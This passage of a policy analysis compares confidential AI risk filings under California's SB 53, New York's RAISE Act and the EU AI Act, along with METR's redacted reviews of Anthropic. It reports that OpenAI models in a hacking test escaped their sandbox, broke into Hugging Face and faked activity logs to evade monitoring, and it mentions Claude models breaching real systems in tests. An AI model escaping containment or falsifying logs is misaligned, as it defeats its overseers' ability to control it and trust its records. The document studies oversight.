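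Officials in the European Union receive much more. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter gives its full framework to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. By the time it puts a model on the EU market, it submits a report with its evaluation results, its safeguards and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. The developer publishes summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and to request only the information they strictly need.

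| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| Confidential filing | Summaries of internal-use assessments | Summaries of internal-use assessments | Full framework and model reports |
| Public documents | Framework and transparency reports | Framework and transparency reports | Summaries, where necessary |
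| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Political efforts to loosen AI regulation have left these filing duties largely intact. The amendments to the AI Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly postpone the rules for high-risk applications, such as software that screens job applicants. In the United States, President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) noted that the task force targets California's laws, but the overview still listed SB 53 as current law in mid-November. A conflicting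 federal statute would override SB 53, but Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported in September 2026 that the country had no comprehensive federal AI law. States have meanwhile added laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois, along with California and New York, among those that have enacted oversight of frontier AI.

In April 2026 Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues proposed a common standard for internal-use risk reports, which a company could use for all three sets of rules. If every company answered the same questions, an official could compare two filings and notice what one had left out, which is hard to do with free-form summaries. But anyone who stole one such report would have everything that three governments had asked for.

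### How California's reports became confidential

SB 53's author, Senator Scott Wiener, originally wanted more of this information to be public. His office announced amendments in July 2025 in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, and the bill then required companies to publish their internal-use risk assessments. On 5 September legislators replaced that requirement with confidential summaries for Cal OES. According to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for the final votes, recent amendments also dropped independent audits planned from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The auditors might have checked the assessments that companies no longer had to publish.

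The California Legislature justified keeping these reports confidential by saying that publishing them could endanger people or make an incident harder to deal with. That is a good reason to hide a description of how a model got past its monitors, but a much weaker reason to hide whether an internal model has crossed a danger threshold. The Legislature did not cite competition as a reason, though Charnock and colleagues consider it the main risk of disclosing internal models' capabilities.

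Anthropic supported the amended bill. It argued that without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to disclose less to compete, and that requiring all of them to disclose would remove this pressure. The argument is sound, but it supports public reports at least as well as confidential ones, since no company falls behind if all of them must publish.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed even the confidential version unless legislators changed it. They called quarterly reports unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might get them from Cal OES. They also quoted the governor's expert working group, which had advised care with details of specific vulnerabilities. But the working group said in the same passage that general details about risks can be public without undermining security, which supports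 publishing at least the safety conclusion.

Legislators could have kept the reports public and allowed companies to redact them. SB 53 already permits redactions in published documents when they are necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The trade groups objected that having to justify each redaction would protect companies less than never having to disclose the material. Their objection was reasonable for internal models, because even a heavily redacted report can alert rivals that a new model exists. Publishing a single report on all internal models on a fixed schedule would reduce that problem.

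Other critics thought the law required too little of companies. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that California had no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Confidential filing makes such enforcement harder, because journalists can't compare a company's conduct with a summary they haven't seen.

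### How a confidential filing can leak

Every agency that holds a copy of a filing is another target for thieves. If each holder has a 3% chance of a serious breach in a given year (an invented figure), independent of the others, the chance of at least one breach among three agencies is 1 − 0.97³, or about 9%. If each agency shares its copy with four others, there are 15 holders and the chance rises to 37%. California's rule limits the damage because a thief who steals a short summary doesn't get the test results. The AI Office holds documents that would be much more useful to a thief, so it needs better security.

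SB 53 exempts the summaries from California's public-records law, so a competitor can't get them through a records request. The exemption doesn't mention officials' emails or notes about the summaries, so Cal OES would need other grounds to withhold those. Anyone in the EU can request documents from the Commission, which can withhold them to protect commercial interests unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure.

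Litigation can also expose a confidential filing, because an exemption from public-records requests doesn't automatically keep a document out of court. A judge can restrict who sees sensitive evidence, but enforcement may require some disclosure. If a company told Cal OES that its model was "below 70" while its logs showed 74, the Attorney General could hardly accuse it of a false statement without explaining what was false. Rivals would then learn roughly how capable the model had been, though probably long after the test.

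Officials may also take jobs with AI companies. They wouldn't need to copy a filing, because a fact like "that company's internal model has already passed the threshold" is easy to remember. The pool of experts is small, so an agency that wants competent readers will hire from the same group as the companies. By the time *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, came out in November 2026, one of its 18 named contributors worked at Cal OES, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. Nothing suggests that any of them misused a filing. Barring officials from joining a developer for a year after they leave would remove much of the competitive value of what they remembered, but it would also make recruitment harder.

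Governments can also pass information to one another. In California, Cal OES and the Attorney General may send incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, federal authorities and other state agencies, after strongly considering risks to trade secrets and security. The provision doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. Article 78 lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have agreed to protect it adequately. Such exchanges would help officials notice if a company gave different accounts to different governments, but each exchange increases the number of bodies holding the information.

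### Who can check a filing and act on it

An agency can hold a developer accountable only if its staff can tell when a filing is wrong. In California, the filing system is run by the cybersecurity centre of Cal OES, the state's disaster-response agency. Legislative analysts expected the new work to cost the office perhaps a few million dollars a year, depending mostly on staffing. Even excellent staff could check little from a short summary. METR, for example, found the flaws in Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 because it saw the questions and other unpublished material.

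SB 53 gives Cal OES little power to follow up on the internal-use summaries it receives. The office must review developers' incident reports, but it doesn't have to review the summaries. The law doesn't authorise it to demand the underlying results, rerun a test or stop a company from using a model. Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty, and the law sets out no procedure for passing an alarming summary to the Attorney General's staff. The European Commission, by contrast, can request documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market.

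California's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers confidential filings, because it isn't limited to public statements. A company is excused if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that reports "below 70" when its logs show 74 would have trouble using that defence. The defence would be easier to use for a developer whose model scored 62 because of weak elicitation, even if better tools would have produced a 74.

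California's maximum penalty of $1 million equals about 18 hours of revenue for the smallest company subject to it. The EU's maximum for large companies, 3% of annual turnover, equals 11 days of revenue. Reputational damage may deter companies from lying more than California's fine does, but it occurs only if the public learns of the false statements.

Employees are especially important when filings are secret, because they may be the only people who know both the test result and what the company reported. SB 53 forbids developers to silence or punish staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may go to the Attorney General or federal authorities if they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. In a retaliation case, once an employee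 shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

Many people who might see a dangerous result don't have this protection. Late amendments removed contractors from coverage, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported criticism that the amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. Other employees can still use an older California law to report suspected illegality, but a researcher who sees a danger that breaks no law may be unprotected. In the EU, protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act began in August 2026. Neither system helps an employee who knows the score but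 has never seen the filing. Developers could easily fix this by showing the people who ran the tests each summary before filing it.

From January 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. SB 53 requires no such report about internal-use summaries, so the public may never learn how many summaries Cal OES received or which companies filed on time. If the filing schedule were fixed in advance, Cal OES could publish a list of companies that had met their deadlines without revealing anything about their models.

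### What California has reported so far

Cal OES has set up an online portal for confidential submissions. Its web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to the portal and lists the accepted reports, which are critical safety incidents and the periodic internal-use summaries. The best public account of the submissions comes from a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, more than seven months after the law took effect. On a three-month schedule, companies should have filed at least two summaries by then.

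Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, which handled SB 53, asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, whether the portal had received any reports. In the transcript published by CalMatters, Snow answered that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on recent incidents and that OpenAI's had not met the reporting threshold. He did not say how many reports the portal had received. He had said earlier that Cal OES "can receive" quarterly summaries, which would help its cybersecurity centre identify patterns that attackers might exploit. Mission Local quoted Bauer-Kahan as saying it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", though the summaries may all have arrived on time.

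The OpenAI incident involved the kind of internal use that the summaries are meant to cover. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Mission Local, OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity as early as May. A frank summary sent to Cal OES at the end of June might have mentioned that activity. But Snow told the hearing that the state had learned of the recent incidents from companies' voluntary public disclosures, not from legally required reports. Bauer-Kahan thought those disclosures were probably more helpful than anything SB 53 would produce.

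KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gave two reasons why OpenAI did not have to report the break-in. Nobody had died or suffered injury or catastrophic harm, and SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. The second reason is open to dispute. The law makes some deception of a developer reportable, except in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. Investigators later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. If that was an attempt to subvert monitoring, and if it showed materially increased catastrophic risk, the incident was arguably reportable. Outsiders can make this argument only because the incident is public. If OpenAI had described it only in a confidential summary, Cal OES could have interpreted the law as KQED did,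 and no outsider could have objected.

California has since acted on the incident, mostly outside the filing system. Cal OES briefed developers on their reporting duties and began to write procedures for handling extreme AI incidents. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation. In October, Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI for details about the security and risks of its models. The state sued in November, and Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta considered the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. A subpoena can obtain the internal records that a summary leaves out, but the state used one here only after the harm had occurred and become public.

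In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which asked for advice on having outside organisations verify companies' filed risk assessments and on making more loss-of-control incidents reportable. The resulting recommendations go further and include baseline standards set by the state, mandatory independent oversight throughout a model's development, and authority to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Most of these recommendations would need new legislation.

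### The precedent of Silicon Valley Bank

Bank supervisors have much more experience with confidential information. In the United States, examiners inspect a bank's records, rate its condition and issue findings on problems the bank must fix. The ratings and findings are secret, and even the bank may not reveal them. Supervisors expect this secrecy to make banks more candid, and they worry that news of a poor rating could start a run.

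Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, collapsed on 10 March 2023. Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve published a review led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, along with many of the confidential documents. The bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Examiners had criticised how it managed liquidity, its ability to meet withdrawals, in late 2021. They lowered its management rating in the summer of 2022 and began to draft a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action calling for improvements, but the bank failed before they finished it.

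Examiners were slower to act on the danger from rising interest rates, which reduced the value of the bank's bonds. In 2020, 2021 and 2022 they noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed this risk, but they issued no finding until November 2022. They also planned to lower the relevant rating, but the bank failed before they did. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of bonds, and depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day.

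The review blamed the bank's managers first, but it also found that supervisors had not fully understood the problems and had been too slow to make the bank fix the ones they identified. It attributed part of the delay to weaker rules and to a policy shift that made supervisors less assertive. Confidential access gave officials much of the information they needed, but they did not act on it in time. Because the findings were secret, depositors, investors and journalists could not ask why so many remained unresolved.

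Publishing the findings might not have saved the bank. Its annual report already showed that the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their book value, a gap almost as large as its entire equity. Few outsiders reacted until the bank announced its loss. Publishing the findings earlier might also have caused the run sooner. The case is better evidence that secrecy can protect slow supervision than that openness would have prevented the failure.

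AI regulators start from a weaker position than the Federal Reserve did. Bank examiners could inspect records and compare them with standardized, independently audited accounts, while Cal OES gets a summary in whatever form the company chooses. Bank supervisors had good information and strong powers but still acted too slowly, so an agency with neither is unlikely to do better. The governor's proposals would narrow the gap, but the Federal Reserve's experience suggests that officials may hesitate to use an emergency shutdown power.

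Failures of supervision can also be harder to repair in AI. The government took over Silicon Valley Bank within a day and guaranteed all its deposits by the end of the weekend, and investigators then had a complete record of what had gone wrong. But nobody can undo the release of a pathogen or reliably recall a stolen model, so a late public review is a poorer substitute for early scrutiny in AI than in banking.

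The strongest reason for secrecy in banking is that news of a bank's weakness can make depositors rush to withdraw their money, causing the bank to fail. That reason also applies poorly to AI, because a model doesn't become more dangerous when people learn that it is above a danger threshold, although the news may encourage rivals to speed up. An AI regulator could therefore set a deadline for fixing each safety problem it finds and, if the developer misses it, publish a short notice that names the developer and the overdue safeguard without giving the model's score.

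## Redacted reports and reviewers who see the full evidence

To produce a redacted report, a developer writes a full account of the risks, cuts the passages it considers too sensitive, and publishes the rest. The public can then read most of the document, whereas it sees nothing of what a developer files with California about its internal models. The developer also shows the full text to a chosen outsider, who says publicly whether the conclusions hold and whether the missing passages matter. This is a form of structured access, which means giving a chosen outsider access to a model or evidence under agreed limits.

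For the hypothetical model, the public version might read "the model scored [redacted], below our threshold of 70". The reviewer sees the score of 62, the test questions and the elicitation methods, and can report that the testing was adequate and the verdict correct. This assures the public that somebody competent has checked the evidence, while revealing little more to a rival than "below 70" alone would. The value of that assurance depends on who chose the reviewer and what the reviewer was free to see and say.

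### Anthropic's rules

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises to keep redactions to a minimum. One permitted reason for redaction is intellectual property, a broad category that covers technical details of models and training, trade secrets and "other confidential business information", which could include an exact capability score.

Since July 2026, the policy has also required Anthropic to disclose that each redaction exists. The company aims to add a brief justification but warns that this will often be very general. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists an "[Appendix redacted]" between appendices on protection levels and the security of model weights, so readers can tell that an appendix is missing but not what it covers. Anthropic believes this report already met the new disclosure rule, so the rule requires little.

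A report counts as "significantly redacted" if the cuts remove information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important for judging the overall risk, so that someone who reads only the public version can't meaningfully decide whether to agree with the report. This test is sensible because it doesn't depend on the number of cuts. Removing only the 62 might meet it, even though fifty cuts about training methods might not. But only insiders apply the test, since the people who can declare a report significantly redacted are Anthropic's chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer (who runs the policy), its board, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, each acting alone. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company and elect part of its board.

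Outside review is required only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research. A heavily redacted report on a model that Anthropic places just below the threshold needs no reviewer. The Trust can still request a public or private review in such cases, but according to The Next Web, it had not done so when the August 2026 risk report came out.

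In a full review, the outsiders receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks for their public comments within 30 days. Their copy may omit only what the law forbids Anthropic to share or what it must withhold to keep its legal rights. Anthropic may divide the sections among several reviewers, as long as at least one reads each section. Dividing them limits what any one outsider knows, but it could also mean that nobody outside sees how the parts fit together. Besides judging the evidence and reasoning, reviewers answer four questions about the redactions:

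1. What is their general nature and scope?
2. Does the reviewer agree with Anthropic's stated reasons for them?
3. Do they strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
4. Does any redacted passage bear on the reviewer's own disagreements with the report?

A "yes" to the last question is especially useful, because readers then know that a dispute depends on evidence they can't see. Reviewers must protect confidential information, such as a model's architecture, cost or size. They may publish anything else, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

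Anthropic also shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version with all regular-clearance staff. Before July 2026, all of these staff were supposed to get the full text. Anthropic explained that it made the change because some information was important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. Employees who spot a misleading redaction can report it anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. They know the work better than any outsider, but their pay depends on the company, and they can't publish the redacted text.

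### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic tried this arrangement before it wrote the rules, in a 2025 pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage work in ways that lead to a catastrophe. It cut text that it expected to increase misuse, or to reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit (Anthropic, 2025). METR received the redacted and unredacted reports, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier conclusion that Claude Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomy.

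METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the redactions as fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ across generations, and the status of internal research. METR confirmed that Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, which gave readers some assurance that nothing else was missing.

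A few of the redactions removed information that METR's own conclusions depended on. Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in capability from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4, based partly on an estimate of growth in "effective compute", the amount of computation that would have been needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. The estimate would interest rivals because it reflects both how much computation a developer used and how much its methods had improved. METR agreed that Anthropic should keep the estimate secret but recommended a public summary. The final report included a statement that METR had received the estimate.

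The review also improved the report. An earlier draft of METR's review raised 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version raised 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had made corrections. For its 2026 reviews, METR published an original and an updated version, so readers could see what Anthropic had changed or was expected to change. For the review of the staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, METR recommended the original, which is more critical.

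In February 2026, Anthropic said it would ask reviewers inside and outside the company to judge the redactions in its sabotage report on Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed each of the five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of these contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. METR also thought that Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside. Overall, it judged that restoring the redacted text would harm Anthropic without adding much to public understanding. METR's corrections were modest, but it needed access to the redacted text to make them.

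The survey review showed that checking redactions can miss evidence that a developer leaves out of the report. The section of the risk report that METR examined had no specific redactions, yet it relied heavily on evidence that the public couldn't see, including internal test suites and the survey itself. METR saw some of that evidence but did not review whether Anthropic should have included it in the report. Unlike a redaction, an omission leaves no mark on the page. The developer with the 62 could write "below 70" even in the full version and have nothing to redact. Under Anthropic's policy, risk reports will document evaluation results, which limits this option, but the policy doesn't specify how much detail they must give.

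### The power to stop publication

METR and Anthropic have a mutual nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic checks METR's reviews before publication. In the pilot, METR understood informally that Anthropic would check only for leaks of confidential information, and Anthropic changed nothing. For both 2026 reviews of Opus 4.6, Anthropic could also veto publication, but it allowed both to appear. METR reworded one minor point in the sabotage review to reveal less about how scale and training had changed since Claude Opus 4.5. METR said it wanted future checks to cover only redactions, with no general veto.

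An unused veto can still influence a review, because an evaluator may soften its criticism for fear that the developer will block publication. Two of the terms reduced this danger. METR could tell people throughout that it was reviewing the reports, so they would have noticed if a review never appeared. It could also say whether Anthropic had redacted anything. Using the veto would therefore have attracted suspicion, though outsiders still wouldn't have known what the review said.

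By October 2026, METR had got the change it wanted. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the team's six members received company hardware, workspace and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic had no veto over publication of their risk analysis. But Anthropic could still redact non-public information.

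In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators freely stated their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

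METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. A trustworthy reviewer's word is a good substitute for a log that plainly shows a score of 62, but redacting ambiguous evidence also deprives the public of the other interpretations that experts could reasonably reach.

### The August 2026 report

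Anthropic redacted an entire incident from its August 2026 risk report. It had asked Claude Mythos 5 to review the draft section on misalignment and to check for omissions and excessive redactions. The check took 24 minutes. The Next Web reported that Mythos 5 first noted its own conflict of interest, then called the section candid and largely faithful. But it judged the missing incident among the most informative about the models' alignment. It wrote that "the public record is poorer for its absence" and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version.

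Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair, but still left the incident out. An AI reviewer can search far more material in 24 minutes than a person could, without showing secrets to anyone outside the company. But Anthropic trained this reviewer, chose what it could read, and decided whether to publish its answer. This kind of check is better for finding passages for an independent person to examine than for approving a company's cuts.

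METR reviewed the same section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had engaged the reviewers under the earlier terms, so it could still veto or redact this review, but it did neither.

METR also saw a private version of the section on automated research, which was less reassuring than the public one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2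 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

This is like announcing "below 70" when the best estimate is 69. The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research also refers to a doubling, in this case of the pace of AI progress, and outside review can become compulsory only once a model crosses it. METR could only tell the public that the case was close because Anthropic had let it read the private version.

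Preparing evidence for an outsider can uncover problems. Anthropic (2026) searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and it found three. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, the company discovered a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth case.

### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, applied structured access to four competitors at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about capabilities, internal use and monitoring, and the pace of progress. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies also privately reported incidents involving their AI agents. METR examined each company's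 internal use of AI during a set period instead of waiting for a model's release, an approach it considers much more promising for assessing risks from misalignment.

METR separated control over the facts from control over the conclusions:

1. METR wrote a private report for each company.
2. Each company decided which non-public facts about itself METR could disclose, and could ask METR to make them anonymous.
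3. METR wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve.
4. One week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy. It then made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to comments.

A company could remove the facts that made METR's conclusion convincing, though it couldn't stop METR from publishing the conclusion. METR mentioned a cut only if it considered the cut highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were cut without any note, so a statement that METR made no important redactions doesn't mean that it made none.

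METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships led it to contest relatively few redactions and to let companies leave without public notice. A commenter on its summary wrote, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." Donors support METR's work, which should make it less dependent on developers' money, but it still needs developers' permission to assess internal models.

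### What silent exit does to a result

Any of the companies could have left before approving the release of its non-public information, and METR would not have announced the departure. A company could therefore read METR's private report about it before deciding whether to stay. As a result, the companies that remain may look better than the full group that joined.

Suppose 100 developers take part in such an exercise, and 30 have a model at 70 or above. Half of those 30 leave after seeing their private reports, and all the other developers stay. The public report then covers 85 developers, of which 15, or 18%, have a model at 70 or above. A reader who treats these 85 as typical will underestimate the true figure of 30%, even though everything in the report is accurate.

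The reader also can't draw a firm conclusion about a company that the report doesn't mention, because it may have left, declined to join or never been invited. Dye's silent managers are protected in the same way, since nobody can tell which of them are hiding bad news. If METR published a list of participants at the start, everyone could see which companies left, and in this example all of those companies would have a model at 70 or above. Companies would foresee this, and some would refuse to join.

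Silent exit weakens wider claims about the industry more than findings about the four named companies, because all four stayed and METR examined each of them. It also gives participants bargaining power. Losing one of only four companies would remove much of the evidence, so METR had reason to avoid pressing any of them too hard. METR said the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

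An evaluator could let companies withdraw quietly until they hand over their evidence, and announce any later withdrawal without giving a reason. Companies could still leave for harmless reasons, such as a legal problem, but they couldn't read a critical draft and then withdraw unnoticed. If this rule deterred companies from joining, the evaluator could publish only the number that had left, without naming them. The public would then know that the sample was incomplete, though rivals might guess which companies were missing.

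### Between no mention and a full report

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues compare options for publishing an outside evaluator's findings, from no mention of the review to a full report. The following table applies that range to the developer whose model scored 62.

| What the public gets | In the hypothetical case | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
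| No mention of the review | Nothing | Nothing, since they don't know there is a finding to ask about |
| Notice of the review | "An evaluator is examining this model" | Ask for the outcome |
| A verdict | "The evaluator agrees that the model is below 70" | Hold the evaluator to its verdict if it proves wrong |
| A verdict with a list of what is missing | The verdict, plus "we could not publish the score or the elicitation methods" | Judge how much they must take on trust, and press for particular items |
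| A reasoned review with small cuts | The elicitation methods and their weaknesses, without the score | Contest the methods |
| A full report | The 62 and all the evidence for it | Contest both the result and the conclusion |

METR's November 2026 assessment is close to "a verdict with a list of what is missing", while its March review of the Opus 4.6 report gave its reasoning, with small redactions. The *Frontier Risk Report* would not have mentioned a company that silently left the exercise.

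A notice of review gives outsiders a lot while leaking little, particularly if reviews follow a regular schedule and so don't signal a new model. A reasoned review is the first option that lets independent scientists find a flaw the evaluator missed. It may also reveal methods that competitors want to copy, so an evaluator might describe weaknesses in the elicitation without detailing the tools.

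The developer and the evaluator should choose the form of publication before the evaluation starts. If the developer can choose afterwards, it will prefer a detailed review when the findings are good and a short verdict when they are bad. Competitors will soon learn to treat a short verdict as bad news, as Grossman's buyers treat a vague label, but much of the public may not.

### How reviewers can leak

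A small review team adds little to the number of people who could leak a report. Suppose each reader has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year (an invented figure), independently of the others. If 200 employees read the report, the chance of at least one leak is 18.1%. Adding six reviewers raises it to 18.6%.

The bigger concern is that an evaluator may work with several competitors. The METR staff who assessed internal models from four companies could probably judge which was ahead, something each of those companies would like to know. Some of these evaluators may later work for a developer, as may officials who read confidential filings. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers from having a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, but it doesn't mention later jobs. In the 2025 pilot, only a small group within METR saw the material at first, but METR later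 let that group share information about the report with the rest of its core staff.

Reviewers can also leak information through their choice of words. Suppose an evaluator calls a model "comfortably below 70" if it scored under 60, and otherwise just "below 70". A rival that knows this habit can infer from "below 70" that the score is between 60 and 69. The evaluator therefore reveals 3.32 bits about the model that scored 62, instead of the 0.51 bits the developer intended. Evaluators could avoid this by agreeing on standard sentences before they see the results, but then they couldn't warn the public that a case was close.

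Redaction marks can similarly leak information. A black bar just wide enough for two digits shows that the score isn't below 10. If a developer notes that a redacted passage about training contains intellectual property, competitors learn that there may be a valuable method to look for. Developers can hide the length of the redacted text by using marks of a fixed size, but they can't explain a redaction without revealing something about what it covers.

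### Choosing a lenient reviewer

A developer that selects its own reviewer has an incentive to pick a lenient one. Honest experts differ in how strict they are and how much evidence they demand, so the developer can do this without choosing someone dishonest.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a risk report contains a serious mistake. A strict reviewer would find such a mistake 80% of the time and a lenient one 30% of the time, and neither would report a mistake that wasn't there. A clean review lowers the chance of a mistake to about 5% if it comes from the strict reviewer, but only to about 15% if it comes from the lenient one. The two reviews might be worded identically, so readers need to know the reviewer's track record.

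METR has seriously criticised Anthropic in public, for example by finding that the section on automated research in the February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. A newer evaluator has no such record. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and is in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. Using more evaluators makes Anthropic less dependent on one organisation's judgement, but also gives it more opportunities to favour those it finds agreeable.

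Anthropic's policy partly addresses this risk. It calls for reviewers with incentives to be candid, and it excludes teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. The Trust must approve the selection, but Anthropic proposes the candidates. A stronger rule would let the Trust or a regulator assign a reviewer from a list of qualified organisations. The developer could object if a candidate had a conflict of interest, but not because the candidate had been strict with another company.

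### Evidence the reviewer has to take on trust

Even a strict reviewer with the unredacted report relies on the developer to supply accurate evidence. In the 2025 pilot, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on. One was that nobody had trained the model to make it quietly worse at the abilities under review. Another was that METR could get roughly the same performance from the model as Anthropic's staff. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR couldn't publish the answers.

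METR tried to check the company's answers by asking employees the same questions before those employees had seen the answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact staff privately. By the time the review came out, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies with the company's.

The checklist did expose one mistake. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning a less reliable record of how the model reached its answer. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

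METR received the effective compute estimates and some of the methods behind them but could not directly verify the figures. Similarly, a reviewer of the hypothetical model could read its score of 62 in a log but would have to trust the developer about which model produced the score, whether anyone had altered the log, and how many other runs there had been.

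## Evaluations run inside attested hardware

Special hardware can give a reviewer evidence for some claims they would otherwise have to take on trust. The developer and the evaluator load the model and the test into a sealed part of a computer, and the hardware signs a statement of what it ran and the result. Nuclear weapons inspectors worked on a similar problem in the 1990s.

### Red and green lights in the Trilateral Initiative

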